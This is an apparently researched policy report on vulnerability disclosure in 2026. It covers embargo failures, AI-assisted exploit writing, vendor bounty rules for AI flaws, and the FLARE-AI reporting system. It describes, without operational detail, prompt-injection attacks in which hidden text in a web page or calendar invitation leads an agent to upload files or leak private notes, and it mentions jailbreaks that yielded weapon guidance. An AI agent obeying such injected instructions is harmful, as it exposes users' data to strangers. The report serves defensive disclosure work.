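Several events in the spring of 2026 persuaded many security specialists that embargoes no longer worked. Most involved ordinary software, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

The best known is Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Together they let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaws to the kernel's security team on 29 and 30 April. According to the timeline in Laovakul and Pawanawiwat's *Dirty Frag*, he also posted proposed fixes to a public mailing list, as the Linux review process requires. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

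On 7 May Kim told the organisations that package Linux for users, such as Ubuntu and Red Hat, about the flaws under an embargo due to end on 12 May. Within hours a stranger published a working exploit for one of them. Kim and the distributors had agreed in advance what to do if that happened, so he released his full account and his own exploit the same day. No distribution had a patched kernel ready. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Microsoft saw attackers using the flaws within 24 hours.

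The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to people who had discovered the same type of flaw independently. SiCk, who published the exploit, gives a different account. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026), he writes that he read the public fix after another researcher had pointed out what it was for, and worked out the attack from that. He says he had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know it existed. He also told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that he had not used AI.

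So the exploit that ended the embargo came from the public fix, not from a leak or a rediscovery. The Linux project had posted the fix to a public list a week before it warned distributors, so the embargo could not keep the flaw secret. Sam James of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, thanked SiCk for the correction in *Re: Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (James, 2026), and took the case as a sign of how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

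Chen's report is the real rediscovery here, and nine hours is extremely fast. It was probably not a coincidence. A related Linux flaw, Copy Fail, had become public in late April, so many people were examining the same part of the kernel. A constant-rate model would not have accounted for this burst of attention.

The "30 minutes" in The Decoder's title comes from an experiment by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. He used a language model to turn the published fixes for React, a toolkit for building websites, into a working exploit in half an hour, which used to take experienced people days. His exploit could only crash a test application on his own machine, so it is weak evidence about more damaging attacks. Still, it suggests that users can't count on having weeks to install a patch.

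Anand also reported a flaw in an online shop that let customers get goods for free. The shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. If that pace is typical for such a flaw, and attackers search at only a quarter of it, their chance of finding the flaw in any week is more than one in three under the model. But this is a single case that Anand chose because it was striking, and a trick for getting free goods attracts more searchers than most flaws.

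Langflow is closer to the subject of AI agents because people use it to build them, but its flaw was ordinary. A stranger could run code on a Langflow server with one web request and no password. The project published its advisory on the evening of 17 March 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes how the security firm set up deliberately vulnerable servers as bait and recorded the first attack 20 hours after the advisory. Nobody had published a proof of concept, but the advisory named the vulnerable address and the way to inject code, which was enough information to build an attack.

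Over two days Sysdig saw attacks from six internet addresses, though it suspects a single operator was behind four of them. About five hours after the first attack, someone began copying the passwords and access keys stored on the bait servers. A real Langflow server often holds keys for paid AI models, cloud accounts and databases. On 25 March CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies until 8 April to fix it, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026). It was the second Langflow flaw on that list in less than a year, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

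Sysdig sells software that detects attacks in progress, so it benefits if people conclude that patching is too slow. Its timestamps are still good evidence, but only of what happens after an advisory. They give no sign that anyone had found the flaw while the project kept it private. The React experiment and SiCk's exploit also began with a public fix. Of these cases, only Chen's report and the eleven reports to the shop bear directly on the risk that someone else finds a flaw while the vendor is keeping it secret.

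### Is the 90-day deadline dead?

According to The Decoder, Anand argues that the 90-day disclosure window is outdated. It made sense when the finder was probably alone, rivals were slow, the vendor had a head start and attackers needed weeks to learn from a patch, but he thinks none of this is still true. If ten people honestly report the same flaw, he reasons, an unknown number of dishonest people have found it too, and a long embargo gives them time to exploit it. He wants vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency from the moment the report arrives.

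Some people who receive these reports have reached a similar view. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote in April that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop handling it under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, said different groups now report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix, according to iTnews.

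In the exchange reproduced in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026), the developer Jacob Bachmeyer argues that the work of keeping a flaw private can delay its repair. If someone else is likely to find the flaw with the same tool, the project may be accepting that delay for no benefit.

Greg Dahlman's reply to Stanley, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026), is the best defence of embargoes. He argues that language models have made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to fix. Dropping the embargo, he says, would not speed up repairs but would turn every report into an emergency, and maintainers get less done when they keep switching between emergencies. He also objects to treating all AI-found flaws alike. Anybody could find a flaw that a small free model finds on a desktop computer, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars'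 worth of computing to find might stay hidden much longer.

ROI AI, a company in the same discussion, said that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. It also doubted that duplicates were common, since it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects now discard AI-written reports without answering, so the lack of a response is weak evidence that duplicates are rare. In *Re: Linux kernel LPE*, Jan Schaumann agreed that embargoes were quickly losing their practical value, but he objected to a firm that published a follow-up to Dirty Frag without warning anyone, apparently to promote its AI tool.

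Defenders have become faster as well. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* notes that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released 423 security fixes in April 2026. Few vendors have Mozilla's staff or experience, but the number is evidence that repair can speed up at least somewhat.

Opponents of long embargoes are right that waiting has become riskier, but a shorter deadline helps mainly by making vendors hurry, and it does harm when they can't or don't. With the tenfold rates in the model, a flaw that stays secret for 90 days has a 46% chance of reaching an attacker. A 30-day deadline cuts that to 19% if the vendor meets it. If the vendor still needs 90 days, publication on day 30 gives every attacker the flaw for the remaining 60, and Langflow suggests that some would use it by day 31.

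Whether the new limits at Project Zero and Anthropic work therefore depends on how vendors behave. The React experiment is a good argument for dropping Project Zero's extra 30 days after a patch, because the patch itself now reveals much of what the delay was meant to hide, but it doesn't support publishing before a patch exists.

An embargo suits hosted AI agents better than it suits Linux, because when Microsoft changes Copilot on its own servers, outsiders have no patch to study and customers have nothing to install. That mostly removes two of the dangers that alarmed people in 2026, exploits built from fixes and slow patching. But other people can still find the same flaw, and sometimes they do. Microsoft credited three separate finders for CoSnitch, and Anthropic has twice told an outside researcher that it already knew about the flaw he was reporting. These are only three cases, and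 the finders who came forward in each were friendly.

Hosted vendors also have the least excuse for delays as long as Microsoft's on the four Copilot flaws whose dates are known. If attackers now search much faster than in 2022, those delays are harder to defend than a 90-day wait for a Linux flaw would have been a decade ago.

A single limit for every flaw is probably wrong, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Duplicate reports are a better guide. Bachmeyer suggests treating a duplicate as a sign that the flaw is already half public, and as a reason to end the embargo and speed up the repair. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose half of all reported flaws are easy to find, and other people report each of them ten times a year on average, while the other half are hard to find, and others report each of them once in ten years. If a second report arrives within a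 week of the first, the flaw is about 99% likely to be an easy one.

Herr and colleagues' data suggest that many such warnings would come within a month, early enough to act on. But the finder can use them only if the vendor shares them. Anand knew that ten people had reported the shop's flaw before him because the shop chose to tell him.

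## What 264 AI vendors say they will accept

Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and Cline all had a channel for vulnerability reports, though Cline left its reports unanswered. Many AI companies have no such channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the reporting rules of 264 AI vendors and found no channel of any kind at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

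### How the researchers chose and read the policies

Many companies advertise AI that they barely use, so the researchers needed a list of companies that really build it. They took product lists in nine categories, including code assistants and model providers, from Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on buying technology. To find each company's disclosure policy, they checked the main bug bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They may have missed a few reporting channels, but they point out that someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

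The other 168 vendors had anything from a full bounty programme to just an email address. The team sorted the text of these documents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards, safe harbor and response times. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI, they split the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by its purpose, such as excluding a type of flaw or giving a reason for the exclusion. Two researchers labelled the same 100 passages separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team also used archived pages to trace 205 AI-related changes to the policies between 2018 and 2025.

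### What the policies cover

About 40% of the 264 vendors paid for vulnerability reports, and 16% accepted them without paying. Another 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Companies that make AI models were the most likely to have a reporting channel. Only 8% had none, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw. Jailbreaking means prompting a model to break its rules, and model extraction means copying a model or its secrets by querying it.

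| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors were most willing to accept a flaw when their policy described it by the harm it causes. They may therefore be more likely to accept a report that a stranger can read a user's mail than a report of a prompt injection, even if both describe the same flaw.

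The figure for prompt injection is of limited use because the study does not separate instructions that a stranger hides in an email from tricks that a user types into their own chat. Some of the four exclusions may cover only the second kind. The ten vendors that explicitly accepted prompt injection are also fewer than 4% of the sample, and most of the others had taken no position.

Safe harbor was much more common in policies that mentioned AI (67%) than in those that did not (18%), as were commitments on response times (65% against 31%). Of all 264 vendors, about one in five offered a safe harbor and one in four committed to a response time. Those commitments ranged from a fixed 90 days to "as soon as possible", so some of them guaranteed little.

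Thirty-three bounty programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty used their ordinary pay scale, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

### Three profiles

Piao and colleagues classify 46 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive.

Nine members of the proactive group, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Twenty-nine, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or attacks to their ordinary lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, excluded AI problems from their bounty programmes but offered an unpaid way to report them.

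Silent vendors had a reporting channel but had not updated their rules for AI. Their general rules may still cover an AI flaw that exposes data. Cursor was in this group. It had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine, but it left Mindgard without updates for months on a different flaw. A finder could not have predicted either response from Cursor's policy.

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the last group, because 96 of its 103 members had no channel for reports. Some of them might welcome a report if one reached them. Only seven vendors explicitly refused AI reports, and one, the bank Nubank, described its refusal as temporary.

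### Why vendors exclude some flaws

The most common reason, which eight vendors gave, was that the flaw had no demonstrable effect on security. Google argued similarly that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. That is a sensible limit for a security bounty, since a user who gets a chatbot to swear has not broken into anything. It does not apply to an agent that follows instructions on a stranger's web page, because the attacker and the victim are different people.

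Seven vendors said the behaviour was expected, and four said the risk was low. GitHub, for example, said it accepted a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Such an exclusion would be easier to defend if the vendor linked to a public description of the danger.

Five vendors excluded flaws that a finder could not reproduce reliably. To avoid missing attacks that work only occasionally, vendors could instead ask finders to report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

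Two vendors said that they could not patch the problem. In a July 2024 copy of its security bounty rules, OpenAI said that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and sent finders to a separate form, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. That is a reason to handle the reports differently, but OpenAI still accepted them. Piao and colleagues take the harsher view that such statements amount to an admission that companies are selling products they can never fully repair.

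Google's early experience suggests that reports about AI products are often worth acting on. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to reduce the risk. That was similar to the rate for its bounty programme as a whole. But Google had already excluded many of the problems it considered hardest to fix, so the figure does not show whether those can be fixed.

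### Policies compared with incidents and research

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports, and with several hundred papers from four security conferences. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%. Only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model misclassify them) were prominent in both policies and research but accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

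This does not mean that vendors have the wrong priorities. A chatbot that insults someone often makes the news, while a thief who uses an agent to copy files may never be noticed. The researchers acknowledge this bias. They recommend that vendors monitor harmful content and share data about it, but do not argue that bug bounties should cover it.

Vendors usually changed their policies after researchers described a problem. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft did not explicitly accept reports of such attacks until 2023. About 70% of mentions of AI in policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers. Some vendors may have accepted reports of AI flaws under their general rules before then.

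The study reports a much shorter delay for prompt injection, partly because it gives a 2020 date for a note on the subject by Asana, a project management software company. That date is hard to believe because the name "prompt injection" caught on only after Willison used it in September 2022, and because the study gives March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. The researchers may have matched a later version of Asana's policy to an earlier date.

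### What the study leaves out

A vendor's policy is a poor guide to what it does after receiving a report. Anthropic and Google were among the nine most encouraging vendors, yet neither issued an advisory after paying Guan for the Comment and Control flaws. None of the 15 elements in the study covers whether a vendor promises to warn its users. The researchers also could not see private bounty programmes or internal testing.

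Gartner's lists favour established products that businesses buy. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to smaller vendors. Their preliminary look suggests that smaller vendors have not yet adopted rules for AI flaws, so the true share of AI companies with such rules may be below 18%.

A few of the study's counts also conflict. It counts 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws, but the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall findings. The age of the data matters more, because it ends in August 2025 and the largest vendors have changed their rules since then.

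### The rules at four large vendors in 2026

OpenAI has changed the most. The study listed it among the vendors whose bounties excluded AI problems, but the Safety Bug Bounty it launched on 25 March 2026 pays for reports of some AI problems. OpenAI now accepts reports that an attacker's text can hijack someone else's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The programme covers products including the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex, and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in occasional private programmes on subjects such as biological risks.

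Google moved AI flaws into a dedicated programme in October 2025. The announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), asked people to report harmful content through the product itself, because that route records the model version and the surrounding conversation. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a presentation by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, explains that the programme covers data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection. One of Google's examples of a qualifying flaw, quoted in OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is an injection that summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* was therefore too broad in reporting that prompt injections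 were out of scope.

Microsoft also distinguishes attacks on other people from attacks on oneself. Its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, which ran in February and March 2026 for participants in a hacking event and offered up to $30,000, generally excluded prompt injections that affected only the attacker. Microsoft also said rewards were unlikely for types of flaw for which it was "actively investigating broad mitigations". A vendor could stretch that wording to cover almost any prompt injection.

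How Microsoft classified a flaw could greatly affect the reward. It offered up to $8,000 for information disclosure and up to $20,000 for a flaw that let an attacker make a Microsoft server fetch an address of the attacker's choice. SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw that sent data out through Bing, involved both.

Anthropic's rules are the hardest to interpret. In May Anthropic (2026) closed an older reporting programme and sent everyone to its public bug bounty. The bounty rules of 7 May cover flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic does not mention prompt injection in them. It does offer a discretionary $100 reward for reports that lead it to document a risk, the same amount it had paid Guan six months earlier.

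### One report sent to four vendors

Suppose a researcher hides an instruction on a web page she controls and asks an agent to summarise the page. In four tests out of ten, the agent uploads a file from her test account to an outside address without asking her. The four vendors' rules suggest they would respond as follows if their products had this flaw.

| Vendor | Likely response | What could change it |
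|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Out of scope at 40% | A success rate of at least 50% |
| Google | Accept | The product falls outside the programme |
| Microsoft | Accept | A severity rating below "important" |
| Anthropic | Uncertain | Evidence of a fault in the code or permissions |

Under OpenAI's rule, the researcher has a reason to keep improving her attack until it works five times out of ten, though the victims would be no safer if she stopped at four. OpenAI might still pay her under a separate clause for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, but it decides these case by case.

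Google's rules fit the report best. According to SecurityWeek, the company pays up to $15,000 for reports of flaws that allow the theft of sensitive data from its main products. At Microsoft, the flaw would resemble EchoLeak. Outside special programmes, Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* set rewards of $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw and $2,500 for an important one.

Anthropic's response would depend largely on how she described the problem. If she wrote that Claude obeyed a malicious page, an analyst might exclude the report as a complaint about the model's responses. If she showed that Claude could upload files to an unapproved site, she would be reporting a fault in the product's code. Anthropic's CVE for Claude Code's overly broad list of approved sites is a precedent. But a report about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands might earn nothing,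 because Anthropic warned in May that it was already working on a general fix for such flaws and would probably close new reports as duplicates.

All four vendors would at least read her report. But if the agent came from a random company in the study's sample, she would have a 36% chance of finding nowhere to send it.

### Secrecy in exchange for payment

A bounty usually comes with limits on publication. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. Yet Anthropic sets deadlines for other companies when it finds flaws in their software. OpenAI's 2024 rules also required researchers to get permission to publish, which OpenAI aimed to give within 90 days. OpenAI now asks finders not to publicise details while it works on a fix.

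Microsoft's terms, updated on 20 November 2026, are stricter. Finders may not describe a flaw to anyone else, including the reviewers of an academic paper, until Microsoft fixes it. They must then withhold exploit details for another 30 days. They lose the bounty if they set a deadline for the fix at any point.

Microsoft has good reason not to pay someone who publishes an attack while customers are exposed. Its ban on deadlines is harder to justify, because Microsoft was slow to fix the Copilot flaws and a deadline is one of the few ways an outsider can press it to move faster. The extra 30 days are also of little use for a hosted product such as Copilot.

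A finder can opt out of Microsoft's bounty programme by email and give up the payment. But Microsoft's promise not to take legal action covers research that follows the bounty rules, so someone who opts out to keep a disclosure deadline may also lose that protection.

Anthropic has the strictest secrecy rules, in a separate programme for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden questions. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish even a resolved jailbreak without consent. The subject justifies unusual caution, since a published jailbreak might also work on another company's model, but that company can't defend against a technique it doesn't know about.

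### What safe harbor covers

Microsoft and Anthropic both promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules in good faith, and each reserves the right to decide who has done so. Microsoft also treats such research as authorised under US computer crime law and waives conflicting restrictions in its other policies. Anthropic promises only not to take legal action, which leaves open whether it might suspend the account of a researcher whose tests look like an attack.

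Neither company can give permission on another company's behalf, which is a particular problem with agents. A researcher who tests whether an assistant will leak email from a connected inbox may be using one company's model and another company's mail service, with permission from only the first. Microsoft says it will not send such a report to the other company until that company has promised in writing not to take legal action. OpenAI tells researchers who test connections to outside tools to follow the terms of whoever runs those tools.

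The finder also has to work out who needs the report. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it separately to each company, and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. Under Microsoft's terms, a researcher who found the same weakness in Claude and Copilot could report it to each maker for its own product but could not tell Anthropic that Copilot had it too. Piao and colleagues want companies that build on someone else's model either to pass relevant reports on or to name the model and direct finders to its maker. Until they do, an outsider has to guess which companies are affected and report to each separately.

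## FLARE-AI: a proposal to send one report to everyone affected

Aonan Guan and his colleagues found the same weakness in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and had to report it three times. Many people who find a shared flaw don't report it to every company affected. In a talk on testing by outsiders, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to email one company, post the flaw on social media before someone else does, or keep quiet because they don't know where to report it.

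Reporting a flaw to one company rarely helps other companies' users. According to *FLARE-AI*, there is little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. A conscientious person who finds a flaw might therefore want to notify a dozen organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in all their forms could take a day or more.

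The project behind *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools* has made part of this work easier with a lookup service that gives a product's security contact and shows whether its vendor offers a safe harbor. The finder still has to know which products to look up and has to write to each vendor.

### From a 2025 paper to a working form

The idea of a shared system developed over about two years. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to machine learning and extending it beyond security. Hundreds of people tried a version of this at that year's DEF CON conference, writing reports with statistical evidence that a model had departed from its documented purpose. An independent panel settled disputes.

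In March 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors published a paper with nearly the same title as his talk. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises its proposals, which were a standard report form, legal protection for researchers, bounties for a wider range of flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, from suppliers of training data to app developers. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

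Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reported that the team planned to build a prototype website and was talking to partners about a trial of the center. The website, FLARE-AI (short for Flaw Reporting for AI), opened on 1 July 2026, but the center does not exist yet.

Before building the site, the team compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belonged to AI companies, and the rest to government agencies, coordinators and public databases.

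| Feature | Systems with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Offers a route to publication | 9 |
| Accepts reports about any company's AI | 8 |
| Has a process for coordinating with other organisations | 8 |
| Allows anonymous reports | 3 |
| Asks whether the finder has published or plans to | 2 |

The coordination figure makes the situation look better than it is. It counts organisations that have a process for sharing reports, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's bug bounty, but a company can have such a process and never use it to warn a rival.

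The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's bounty to 53 for MITRE's database of attacks on AI. To identify the model, most asked only for its name. Vendors told the team that they also need the version and how the finder accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on the maker's website and inside another company's product.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but none for Microsoft. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. The researchers wanted a short form, but the people who receive reports wanted more detail. These sessions helped the team remove confusing questions. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

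### Reporting a flaw in three agents

Suppose a researcher finds that text hidden in a calendar invitation can make three companies' assistants send a user's private notes to a stranger. Two of the assistants use a language model from a fourth company. In 20 attempts on each assistant, the attack works 12 times on the first, 5 on the second and once on the third.

FLARE-AI takes her through eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She knows of no victims, but an attacker could clearly use the flaw, so she gets the vulnerability version of the form. If she had answered yes to the last question, the site would have refused the report and referred her to the proper authorities, because even submitting such material may be illegal.

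She then selects the affected systems. She should include all three assistants and the model that two of them share, because the site uses these choices to suggest recipients. She can also leave her contact details. Some of the academics the team consulted were unsure whether to list each affected model separately.

The later questions depend on her earlier answers. Because an attacker could use the flaw, she has to consider what access they would need and what they would gain. The site shows her the usage policies of the products she selected, so she can point to any rule the assistants' behaviour breaks. The site has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society, which the team added because a fault that seems minor for one user may be serious across millions of users. She also describes how to reproduce the attack and says when she intends to publish.

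A report has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The success rate is optional, but she should include it, because an analyst who tries the attack five times on the third assistant has a 77% chance of seeing it fail every time.

The site turns her answers into a machine-readable file that labels each piece of information, so a vendor's system can read the product, version and type of flaw without anyone retyping them. FLARE-AI can also convert the file into the formats other organisations use. She can download the file and send it herself, and the site does not have to keep a copy.

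In the last step, she chooses who receives the report. The site preselects developers, coordinators and databases that seem relevant. She should check this selection because some of the databases are public. Under the team's design, those databases receive only the information meant for the public, but she may not want even the products' names to appear before the vendors have fixed the vulnerabilities.

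If one of the assistants is Microsoft's, she could also lose the bounty by sending everybody the same report, because of Microsoft's secrecy terms. She would have to write a separate report for Microsoft, which is the kind of work FLARE-AI should save her.

### Who receives the reports

FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened. Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to take them, but did not name those organisations. The researcher would have to send the file herself to everyone else on her list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE, Hugging Face and CERT/CC had helped develop the system, and several of the organisations involved had promised to connect to it. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have used it since.

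More is known about CERT/CC than about any other recipient. *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a Carnegie Mellon engineer connected FLARE-AI to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosures. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected vendors. They can also issue a CVE, which Guan's team never got from the three vendors it reported to.

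A coordinator can also look for affected vendors that the finder missed, which the form can't do. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the systems the finder selects, so if a fourth assistant has the same weakness and she never tested it, its vendor may not be told. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, says finders aren't looking across all the vendors that might share a flaw, and she expects her colleagues to do so. In the invented case, they could ask other makers of assistants how their products handle calendar invitations.

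Someone must also decide when to publish. Suppose the three vendors need 20, 45 and 120 days to fix the flaw. If the first publishes an advisory on day 20, attackers may try the same method on the other two assistants. If it waits for the slowest vendor, its own customers will not learn for another 100 days that a stranger may have read their notes. It could tell them to check old calendar invitations, but that would hint at the method to attackers. CERT/CC's usual 45-day limit would give two of the vendors time to finish, but the third vendor's users would be exposed to a public, unfixed flaw for 75 days.

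Leaks are another reason why it isn't always best to notify everyone who might be affected. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three companies and 22% with twelve. It would make sense to start with the companies that can fix the flaw or protect their users, and to tell the rest when a fix is close.

FLARE-AI leaves these decisions to the finder and the recipients. She can state when she plans to publish, but the form doesn't commit the vendors to a common date. The center that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 would have set one.

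### A clearinghouse with more authority

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes that an independent organisation take on that role for jailbreaks. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies and governments. He has personal contacts at many of these companies, but says the companies still dispute how serious his findings are and promise no action.

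The proposed clearinghouse would accept reports year-round and verify each submitter's identity. It would grade each jailbreak on a published scale, so that a company could no longer quietly play down a flaw in its own model. It would then notify every affected company and relevant government body at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund that the companies contribute to, and release statistics on how often people break each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

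The proposal would require companies to loosen their confidentiality clauses, and there is at least one precedent. Anthropic has a programme for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, and participants may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic became this open because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended.

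Much of this would also work for hijacked agents. Notifying all the vendors at once would have spared Guan's team from approaching them one by one. Independent grading would also have been useful, since Anthropic and GitHub rated similar flaws so differently. Statistics on repair times might help even more, because a customer choosing between assistants is unlikely to search several companies' write-ups for figures like those on Copilot.

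However, the clearinghouse would have to grade hijackings differently from jailbreaks. The severity of a jailbreak depends mainly on what the model reveals, while that of a hijacking depends on what the product allows the agent to do. The calendar flaw, for example, might deserve a high grade in an assistant that can send files and a low one in an assistant that can only display text. The clearinghouse would therefore need to grade a flaw separately for each product, and again when the vendor adds a tool.

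There are also far more companies to notify. Only a handful make the most advanced models, but hundreds sell AI products. Over a third of the vendors that Piao and colleagues surveyed had no channel for reports. Many of these vendors could not afford to contribute much to a bounty fund.

Identity checks are easier to justify for jailbreaks that reveal how to make weapons. For most agent flaws, they might do more harm than good by discouraging hobbyists and people who fear legal trouble from reporting. FLARE-AI lets finders remain anonymous, which suits these flaws better, although an anonymous finder can't easily answer a vendor's questions.

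A clearinghouse would also need a rule for which reports to embargo. It could use the one in *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The policy reserves advance notice mainly for flaws that attackers could exploit to cause harm in the near term and that have a feasible technical fix. A flaw that lets an assistant send notes to strangers without approval would qualify. Another prompt that gets past a filter usually would not, unless it worked as widely as a universal jailbreak.

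### Storage, participation and poor reports

Anyone who broke into a clearinghouse would get a collection of working attacks on products that people still use. To reduce this danger, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. This protects the website but not the copies it sends out, which stay in the recipients' systems until somebody deletes them.

Not storing reports also has drawbacks. A site that keeps nothing cannot publish repair times or show a finder that other people have reported the same flaw. Duplicate reports are among the best signs that an attacker may find it too. A clearinghouse could make storage less risky by keeping the product, the type of flaw and the date, and deleting the attack instructions once the vendors confirm that they have them. Anyone who stole the remaining records would still learn where to look, but would have to work out the attack.

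Vendors may also decline to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some prefer not to acknowledge reports because a written record of a danger could help someone sue them later, but they offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular unanswered report. A better form would not have stopped Cline and Cursor from ignoring reports that reached them through proper channels, though published statistics might have if they listed the vendors that never replied.

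The US government faces the same question with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that it announced in July 2026. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* notes that its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government had promised too much, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

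The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a bill in Congress, would give AI flaw reporting some official backing but would not force vendors to join. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary reporting programme and report its findings to Congress within three years, according to the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, one of its sponsors. An amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) includes a national database of AI flaws, which NIST could run itself or leave to another body. AI legislation in general has moved slowly, and by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

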